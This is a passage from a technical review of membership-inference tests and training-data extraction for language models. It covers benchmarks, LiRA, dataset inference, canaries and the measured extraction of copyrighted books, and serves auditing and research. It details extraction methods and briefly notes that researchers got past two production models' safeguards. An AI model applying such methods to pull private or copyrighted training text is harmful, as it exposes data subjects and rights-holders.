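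For the arXiv papers of all dates, the blind test flagged any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even one month makes a difference, because papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from February. Formatting helped distinguish members from non-members among the Gutenberg books, even though the books look well matched by publication date. The site had changed the ending of a link in the preface it adds to each book from ".htm" to ".html". When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their blind test still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

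The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, because most of the blind tests were trained on labelled members and non-members, which the attacks did not have. The date rule for WikiMIA was an exception and needed no training. If a blind test does well on a dataset, results on that dataset cannot show whether an attack picks up anything from the model.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They chose the threshold that correctly classified the most excerpts from 50 books ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They then tested excerpts from 100 books in Books3, a pirated collection. For nearly 90 of these books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts, which they considered strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on them.

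The model may well have been trained on the Books3 titles, but the test doesn't establish that. Its threshold separates older books from books published in 2023, and the Books3 titles are all older. A fair control would have used older books known to be absent from the training data, which are very hard to find. The test is also a poor basis for an accusation because choosing a threshold for overall accuracy doesn't control the false-positive rate.

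The same scores generally perform much worse on better-matched data. MIMIR, another benchmark, takes its members from the Pile, the public dataset on which the Pythia models trained, and its non-members from a part of the Pile that was set aside before training. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, Kwak and Kim report an AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%++ on the shortest WikiMIA texts, but only 0.58 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts and 0.52 on its general web pages. GitHub code was the exception, at 0.74. Researchers still rely on date-based benchmarks. In September 2026, more than two years after the first blind tests, Ke and colleagues published their score with main results from WikiMIA and a similar dataset of Stack Exchange posts, and put the MIMIR results in an appendix.

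### Two benchmarks with matched texts

Web data is full of duplicates, so a text that MIMIR labels a non-member may be nearly identical to one that the model trained on. MIMIR excludes non-members if more than 80% of their 13-word sequences also appear in the training data. This leaves a lot of overlap, and because the filter applies only to non-members, it may also make them differ from members in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a blind classifier, which doesn't use the model at all, can reach an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of this data. It isn't clear how much of the GitHub result such differences explain.

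CheckMIABench (June 2026), by the researchers who wrote *Pandora's White-Box*, avoids the problem by using the order of training. Developers remove duplicates, shuffle the data, and train on it in that order. At any checkpoint during the first pass, the texts the model has already seen and those still to come are therefore two random samples of the same collection. CheckMIABench uses Pythia checkpoints from step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass, and treats earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members.

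Four blind classifiers, each trained on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members and tested on 1,000 of each, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the two groups were alike. Six attacks, including the raw loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing. At a 1% false-positive rate, the raw loss identified at most 0.7% of members and zlib at most 1.6%. An attack called MoPe identified the most, 2.5% on the smallest model, but only 0.6% on the largest.

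With 1,000 texts in each group, the experiment could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but not one high enough to be useful to an auditor. However, the models are small by current standards and had seen each text only once. The method also requires public training data, checkpoints and the exact training order, so it can show whether a test works in general but can't be applied to a model such as Llama. Comparing the target with many reference models takes much more compute, but does succeed on some pre-training data.

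OLMo-Detect, from October 2026, covers larger models and all stages of training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*OLMO-DETECT*, 2026) built it from OLMo 2's public data. They took non-members from the same nine sources as the training data and discarded any text that had 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training corpus.

They then chose members to match the non-members. For example, AI2 had kept only web pages above a certain quality score, so the researchers took members from just above that cutoff and non-members from just below it. A program then swapped texts in and out of the member group until the group's dates, word frequencies and total length were close to those of the non-members, which took 10 million proposed swaps. A blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source.

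They tested 18 methods on four versions of OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. These are the average AUCs for the scores described above (they did not test subtraction of a second model's loss):

| Score | Pre-training | Mid-training | Later fine-tuning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
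| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Neighbours | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Zlib's overall figure of 0.68 was the best of any method. One method trained on labelled examples equalled it, but fell to 0.61 on sources it hadn't trained on. Min-K%++, the best earlier attack on WikiMIA, did worse than the plain loss. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, with little further gain at 32 billion.

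The average AUC of the more effective methods varied widely by source. It was 0.50 for academic papers and 0.62 for ordinary web pages, but 0.88 for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On the largest model, zlib separated GSM8K's training questions from its test questions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Mid-training looks so easy to detect in the table because GSM8K is one of only two sources that represent it. Without the three sets of textbook-style mathematics, the differences between stages mostly disappear.

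Repetition doesn't obviously explain the result, because the average web page among the members occurred nine times in the training data and the average GSM8K problem only six. But these counts include only exact copies. The mid-training data also included MetaMath, a dataset of rephrased questions from GSM8K and a similar collection, so the model may have trained on each problem in many forms. Either way, an auditor has a much better chance of finding out whether a model trained on a set of mathematics problems than whether it trained on a research paper.

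Even 0.68 may be an overestimate. The researchers removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, but they could not do the same for the members. The members may therefore contain more stock phrases, which any model can easily predict. The blind classifier would probably miss this difference because it uses only individual words, and the matching program had already made the word frequencies similar. Computing the same scores with a model trained on neither group would be a stronger check.

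The researchers also tested the methods without matching members to non-members. They kept the non-members of seven sources but replaced the members with a random sample of the training data, as a less careful auditor might. The AUC of every method that doesn't learn from labelled examples changed significantly on at least three of the seven sources, by as much as 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the raw loss rose by 0.29, which made it look like a good test, while that of zlib fell by 0.31, so that it ranked most non-members above most members. Neither change had anything to do with what the model had learned. Because mismatched controls can raise or lower a score, an auditor can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

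### How many flagged texts are members

Even with perfectly matched controls, a broad scan has low precision when members are rare. Suppose that an auditor scans a million documents, of which one in a thousand was in the training data, using a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 50 |
| Non-members | 999,000 | 9,990 |

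Only 50 of the 10,040 flagged documents are members, or about 0.5%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This test is five times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by five, here from 1 in 999 to 5 in 999.

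If other evidence, such as a leaked document or a near-verbatim output, already puts the probability of membership at 50%, the same flag raises it to 83%. A broad scan needs a far lower false-positive rate. For half of the flagged documents in this example to be members, the test would need to keep its true-positive rate of 5% while wrongly flagging only one non-member in 20,000. Confirming that rate would take several times 20,000 matched controls.

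## Calibrating with reference models and pooling weak evidence

A loss of 2.95 may be low for one text and high for another. Ideally, an auditor would compare a text's loss with the loss it would have had if the developer had left it out of the training data. Nobody can observe that second loss in a finished model, but the auditor can estimate it by training other models, some with the text and some without. Researchers call these reference models or shadow models.

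### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this idea into the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which is still the standard strong test. It works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of texts that resembles the target model's training data and includes the texts to be tested.
2. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, copying the target's architecture and training settings as closely as possible. About half of the models will have trained on any given text, so the same models can be used to test every text.
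3. For one text, compute the loss under every reference model. Separate the losses of the models that trained on it ("in") from those of the models that did not ("out").
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group, using its mean and standard deviation.
5. Compute the target model's loss on the text, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.

Suppose that the "in" losses have a mean of 2.9 and the "out" losses a mean of 3.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the target's loss is 2.95. That is 0.5 standard deviations from the "in" mean and 1.5 from the "out" mean, so the ratio is

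$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-1.5^2/2}}=e^{1}\approx 2.7.$$

The observed loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. This raises a 50% probability of membership to 73%, but a 1% probability only to 2.7%. For an easier text, with a mean loss of 2.7 for models trained on it and 2.9 for models that weren't, the same loss of 2.95 would give a ratio of 0.05, which is strong evidence against membership.

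A version that takes less compute uses only "out" models, so the auditor can train them before knowing which texts to test. The auditor then estimates how often a non-member would have a loss this low. In the example, this is 6.7% of the time, so the auditor would not flag the text at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

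Most of the original LiRA experiments used image classifiers. The only language model was a small GPT-2 trained for 20 epochs on half a million Wikipedia sentences. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 1.4% of the members, compared with 0.1% for the raw loss. On two image datasets, it identified 8.4% and 27.6%.

LiRA needs dozens or hundreds of reference models to estimate its two distributions. RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) proposed in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, can work with one or two. It divides the probability the target model gives a text by the average probability the reference models give it, then does the same for many other texts from the same population. The score is the share of those texts with a lower ratio than the tested text, usually by some minimum margin. A text whose ratio is higher than those of 970 out of 1,000 others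 scores 0.97, which is not enough for a 1% false-positive rate. This method is much like subtracting a second model's loss and then checking the result against matched controls.

### Results on models trained from scratch

For years it was unclear whether membership tests did badly on large language models because the tests were weak or because there was little signal to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web pages. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that to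 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from a well-known estimate of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
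| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every AUC is above 0.5, so the models retain some evidence of membership. But none reaches 0.7, even though the attacker knew the architecture, the training settings and the exact pool of texts. In the worked example, the two means were two standard deviations apart, which would give an AUC of 0.92. An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations.

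Attack success shows no steady trend with model size. The researchers had expected similar results at every size, because the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repeating the training data mattered more. The 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset. Making two passes through half of that dataset instead, with the same amount of computation, raised the AUC to 0.744 but did not help at low false-positive rates. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, and the attack was almost perfect after 13 passes.

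Even LiRA's most confident answers were often wrong. For the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA scored about 14 million texts, half of them members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, only 713 were members. Being in this top group therefore multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5.

Success at membership inference also did not correlate with success at extraction. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those texts and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50. For the most extractable member, the probability was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the continuation. The difference between membership inference and extraction matters in a copyright case about whether the model contains a copy.

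The researchers also compared LiRA with RMIA. RMIA did better with four reference models (an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). LiRA also seemed to do better with only one or two reference models, where RMIA is supposed to have its greatest advantage. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had tested RMIA on images and shopping records, so their results may not carry over to language models.

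Which texts an auditor flags with LiRA also depends partly on chance events in training. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained image and shopping-record models repeatedly and found that the set of examples flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a lot from run to run. They also set the thresholds using only reference models, as an outsider would have to. The actual false-positive rates then missed their targets, and precision often fell well below its earlier near-perfect level when at most 10% of the candidates were members.

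### Who can afford reference models

Outsiders can rarely run LiRA on a released model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Hayes and colleagues' largest model trained on 20.4 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 5,800 times as much computation, and the attack would need 128 such models. The outsider would also need similar training data and the developer's training settings, much of which is usually secret. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using these attacks in routine audits. A developer could run such an attack on smaller versions of its own model, but results vary unevenly with model size, so it is hard to predict the result at full scale.

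Fine-tuned models are more exposed because their datasets are smaller, developers often make several passes through them, and the base model is a ready-made reference. Training more references is also feasible. In the experiments by Ilić and colleagues, fine-tuning and testing a model took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, so 128 references would take about five days. An attacker who has no similar data can have the target model generate some and fine-tune a reference on that, as the earlier method SPV-MIA does.

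How the developer fine-tunes the model makes a large difference. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on news summaries, once by updating all of the weights and once with LoRA. These are the true-positive rates of their token-by-token test at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

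### Testing many texts together

A rights-holder usually cares about a whole archive rather than one paragraph. Dataset inference tests many texts together, comparing a suspect set with a held-out set that the model cannot have trained on. Averaging over many texts can be informative even if each one provides only very weak evidence.

Suppose that training shifts the scores of members by 0.1 standard deviations. For individual texts, that gives an AUC of only 0.53. But with 1,000 suspect texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the random error in the difference between the two averages is much smaller, and the shift gives

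$$z=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}}}\approx 2.2.$$

A difference this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. With only 100 texts in each set, $z$ would be 0.7, which is almost no evidence.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed the method for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. No single membership score worked on every kind of text, so they computed 52 scores for each text, including versions of the loss, zlib and Min-K%. They used some of the suspect and held-out texts to learn which combination of scores best separated the two groups. They then applied that combination to the remaining texts and tested whether the groups' average scores differed.

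They tried it on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile, using the Pile's own validation data as the held-out sets. With 1,000 texts, the test correctly detected the training data in all 20 parts at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. More than half of the parts needed only about 100 texts. The test gave no false positives when the researchers compared two sets of validation texts, neither of which the model had trained on. But those checks used sets of only 500 texts, so they were less likely to pick up small differences in content.

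Pooling magnifies such differences just as it magnifies evidence of training. If the held-out texts were simply harder to predict by 0.1 standard deviations, $z$ would also be 2.2. With 10,000 texts in each set, $z$ would be about 7, and a developer who had not used the data would look certain to have done so.

This can happen even with texts by one person. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. In all five versions of the experiment, a test comparing two groups of the remaining posts wrongly identified one as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 or less. The gap between the groups tended to grow as they took more excerpts from each post. Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so 25 excerpts from one post are not 25 independent pieces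 of evidence, and an auditor should count documents as well as excerpts.

### Whether a membership test can prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. To prove that a developer used a text, an accuser must show that the test would rarely have flagged the text if the developer had not used it. That false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the text across repeated training runs without it. An outsider can't retrain the model, so they measure a different rate, which is how often the test flags other texts.

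The two rates can be very different. In the paper's example, randomness in training gives a model that has not trained on the disputed text a 50% chance of having a very low loss on it. The model's loss on every other non-member is always high. The false-positive rate measured on those other texts is therefore zero, but the chance of a false accusation is 50%. LiRA addresses this problem by retraining, so it is hard to replace with a method that uses less compute.

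Maini and colleagues suggested that authors could use unpublished drafts as held-out data. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs from its drafts in quality and structure. Even perfectly matched drafts would be flawed held-out data, because publication changes what else is on the web. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version better, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites that mention Harry Potter.

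Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date doesn't help much either. The developer may have collected data from their source much earlier, in which case the supposed members aren't members, and an official cutoff date may be wrong. At best, the comparison covers only texts published shortly before the cutoff.

The objection is strongest when a membership score is the main evidence against a developer. A score can still help an auditor decide which texts to investigate, or it can add to other evidence.

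### Marker texts and synthetic held-out sets

A rights-holder who plans ahead can get a valid false-positive rate without retraining any model. Before publishing an article, they choose a string at random from a large set of candidates and insert it, perhaps hidden in the page's code. Researchers call the inserted string a canary. Later, the rights-holder computes the model's loss on the canary and on the other candidates, or a random sample of them, and sees where the canary ranks.

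If the model did not train on the marker, its ranking has nothing to do with the random choice. With $N$ candidates, the chance that the real one is among the $k$ with the lowest loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{N}.$$

If the marker has one of the 10 lowest losses among 1,000 candidates, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. This holds for any model, because the randomness comes from the choice of marker and not from training. The rights-holder should record the candidates and the choice in advance, so that nobody can accuse them of picking the marker afterwards. The marker should also be meaningless, so that people don't discuss it elsewhere.

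The guarantee limits false accusations but does not ensure that the test will detect anything. A developer's filters may remove the marker, or the model may train on it once and retain too little to affect the marker's rank. The test also can't help with works the developer collected before anyone added a marker.

Watermarking spreads a similar random signal through the whole text by subtly favouring certain words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the signal can be detected when only 5% of the training text carries it. *LexiMark* (2025) substitutes words to make membership easier to detect. On a fine-tuned Llama model, groups of just six members and six non-members gave an average p-value below 0.05. This is weak evidence about pre-training, where any one author's work is a far smaller share of the data.

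For works that are already public, Zhao and colleagues propose a synthetic held-out set. They cut the author's documents into short passages and fine-tune a Llama 3 model on some of them. The model then writes new endings for the other passages, and the test compares these with the real endings. GPT-4 paraphrases did not work, because a classifier could tell them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, helped by words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With the fine-tuned model's endings, the AUC fell to about 0.52.

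To allow for the remaining difference, they train two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the target model. They conclude that the target trained on the author's work if the scores significantly improve the classification. On the blog posts, the scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for members ($p=0.01$), but only from 53.8% to 53.9% for non-members ($p=0.13$).

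The method also correctly classified member and non-member sets from 16 parts of the Pile at a p-value threshold of 0.05. Four of the non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used would have wrongly flagged them as training data. The method can't rule out the Harry Potter problem, because the real endings, unlike the synthetic ones, may have influenced other pages. A large target model may also detect differences between human and synthetic writing that the small text classifier misses. Repeating the test on a comparable model known not to have trained on the author's work would help reveal such errors.

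An auditor who already knows some members can try to correct for poorly matched non-members. *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how scores vary with content among the available non-members, then predicts what non-members resembling the training data would have scored. It estimates the error by making similar predictions within the non-members, whose true scores are known, and reduces the leakage estimate accordingly. The prediction is least reliable when the training data contains kinds of text that the non-members lack. The method measures how much a model leaks overall, so it suits a developer's own audit better than a dispute over whether a particular work was used.

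To test for benchmark contamination, researchers can also commission new questions that match the old ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of GSM1k, whose makers matched it to GSM8K on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers. Braun considers such a match only approximate and recommends checking it with a blind classifier. The two groups are exactly comparable only if the questions included in training were chosen at random, which requires control over the training. Most benchmarks have no matched set yet, so they can't be tested this way.

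## Computing the probability that a model reproduces a text

A model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it. The usual test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix and prompts the model with the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extractable. When developers release a model, they often report the share of passages that pass this test.

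Testing for memorization with greedy decoding takes little compute, but the result can depend on a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The model ranked each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix as most probable, but it ranked the 37th second. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different token there and never returned to the passage. When sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token suffix, so a user who tried six times would probably see it at least once.

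### Extraction probability

To output a suffix of $k$ tokens, the model has to pick each correct token in turn. The extraction probability is therefore the product of the separate token probabilities:

$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i \mid \text{prefix and earlier suffix tokens}).$$

In the ferry example, the model trained on the timetable hundreds of times gave "nine" a probability of 0.9 and the full stop 0.5. Prompted with "The ferry leaves at", it would complete the sentence correctly with probability $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$. The other model gave "nine" a probability of 0.05 and the full stop 0.5, so it would do so with probability $0.05\times 0.5=0.025$.

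Over longer passages the product shrinks quickly. If a model gives every token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, the extraction probability is only

$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. A figure that looks small can therefore reflect very confident predictions. In the other direction, Cooper and colleagues found a 275-token passage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces with probability 36.1% from a 25-token prefix. That requires an average probability of more than 99.6% per token.

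The loss contains the same information. If $L$ is the average loss over the $k$ suffix tokens, then $p=e^{-kL}$, provided that the model samples from its unmodified probabilities.

An extraction probability depends on the prefix length, the suffix length and the sampling rule, so an audit should report all three. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prefix. A longer one identifies the passage more precisely. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues found that lengthening the prefix from 50 to 100 tokens often raised the probability to well above 90%. But a longer prefix assumes that the user already has more of the text.

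The suffix is also usually 50 tokens long. Models can often complete shorter suffixes without having trained on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles newer than its training data about a quarter as often as suffixes it had trained on. A much longer suffix can make memorized text harder to detect, because each extra token lowers the suffix's probability even when the model has memorized the passage well.

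The usual sampling rule is top-k with $k=40$ and a temperature of 1. At each step, it keeps only the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, the extraction probability is exactly zero. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, so it usually makes well-memorized text easier to extract.

### What access to probabilities saves

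Someone with the weights can run the prefix and suffix through the model together and read off every token's probability in a single forward pass, without generating anything. Someone who sees only text output has to keep sampling until the suffix appears. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To reach a chance of at least $c$, the number of attempts must satisfy

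$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For small $p$ and a 95% chance, this is about $3/p$.

| Extraction probability | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| One in a million | About 693,000 | About 3 million |

One forward pass therefore computes a probability that would take about 3 million samples just to detect. Estimating it to within about 10% would take about 100 reproductions of the text, or 100 million samples. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the passages appeared about as often as the forward pass predicted.

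Counting repeated attempts raises the measured leakage considerably. On 10,000 emails from the training data of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the greedy test extracted 1.3%, while an adversary with unlimited attempts could extract 9.04%. Few of these successes are likely to be due to chance. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection the model had not trained on.

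The greedy test can overstate the risk when a user makes only a few attempts. It took more than 17 attempts per email for 1.3% of the emails to have a 50% chance of appearing. The choice of test can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of attempts.

The difference between measuring and sampling is largest for very improbable text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages covering 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. Passages covering 68.5% had probabilities above $10^{-21}$, which the researchers considered high enough to indicate memorization, based on a comparison with a newer book by the same author. A 95% chance of sampling a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$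 would require about $3\times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. An auditor with the weights can therefore find memorized text that users are unlikely ever to see, and a report should distinguish it from memorized text that they are likely to see.

### Measuring whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied this method to 17 open-weight models and 50 books from the pirated collection Books3. They chose the books deliberately to include bestsellers, academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

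Outsiders don't know how a model's training software divided up each book, so the researchers tested the whole book. They took a 100-token window at the start, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix, and computed the extraction probability. They then moved the window forward 10 characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gave about 27,000 windows.

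A part of the book counts as covered at a threshold of 1% if at least one suffix that includes it has an extraction probability of 1% or more. The results for two books show how much coverage varies:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.3% | 90.9% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
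| Llama 1 65B | 4.4% | 25.5% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Coverage is a generous measure. A 50-token suffix is around 200 characters long, so each character falls in about 20 different suffixes, and any one of them can make it count. The model is also given 50 tokens of the real book before each suffix. A coverage of 90.9% means that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* in pieces, but not that a user could get the whole book by asking for it.

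To test whether the same model would reproduce the pieces as one continuous text, the researchers gave it only the first line of chapter one, which is 60 tokens long. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step (here eight) instead of just one. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and they fed its output back in as the next prompt, up to 3,000 tokens. This produced almost the entire book, with a word-level similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is identical.

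They needed nine attempts to find settings that worked. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so they replaced its end-of-text marker with the next chapter heading. Most of the remaining differences were in formatting. The Books3 copy has British spellings such as "Mum", and some of these also differed in the generated text, so the model may have learned the book at least partly from another edition.

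Most research and release reports give an average extraction rate, which does not show results like these. If a model could reproduce every passage of one book in a thousand and nothing from the others, its average would be 0.1%. Its developer could fairly call memorization rare, but that would not rebut a complaint from the author of the one book. Likewise, a high average does not help an author such as Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim* and is one of those suing Meta, if the model barely memorized his own book.

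Model size also doesn't reliably predict whether a model can reproduce a particular text. Llama 1 30B reproduces a well-known sentence about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby* with probability 35.2%, compared with 21.0% for the larger Llama 1 65B. Pythia 12B was trained on *Harry Potter* but can reproduce almost none of it. Anyone making a claim about a specific model and work therefore has to test that model on that work. Whether memorizing a book makes the model an infringing copy is a legal question.

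### Counting near-verbatim copies

An exact match can fail because of a single comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations that differ from the real suffix by at most five edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the total probability of all such continuations.

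Nobody can add them up directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling is possible but slow, and measuring a total probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead adapted beam search:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
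2. Keep the 20 most probable results, extend each of them in the same way, and again keep the best 20.
3. At the 50th token, keep all of the results, up to 800 complete continuations, each with its exact probability.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the real suffix.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded other close matches. The search tends to work well for memorized text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can contain at most 9 tokens that aren't the model's top choice. It takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

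For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact wording with probability 14.3%. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different version, so the passage fails the older test. The probability that the model produces a near-verbatim copy is at least 71.6%.

On passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, each change to the method found more:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
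|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training data, so looser matching did not simply let in lucky guesses.

For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the 0.1% threshold only when the researchers allowed small edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero. The difference was often trivial. In one passage, which an exact-match audit would have missed, the model's version differed from the book's by a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim probability was 77.7%.

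Near-verbatim matching is also the practical choice for commercial systems that hide their probabilities, since an auditor can only compare the generated text with the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four such systems to continue a book from its opening words and measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text. For *Harry Potter*, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their other experiments recovered 10% or less of the book.

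These percentages measure what the models produced in particular runs, so they aren't comparable with the coverage figures for open-weight models. They also can't be used to rank the four models by memorization, because the researchers used different settings for each and had to get past the safeguards of two, Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers couldn't measure what it might have memorized beyond that.

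### Reproduction in ordinary use

Few people prompt a model with the exact opening of a training document. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They used three models with public training data: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on Danish, and OLMo 3 32B. They built searchable indexes of the data, the largest 52 TB, so they could look up every output instead of checking it against one expected suffix.

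Each experiment produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. These are the shares that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, with the range across models and datasets:

| Prompt | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

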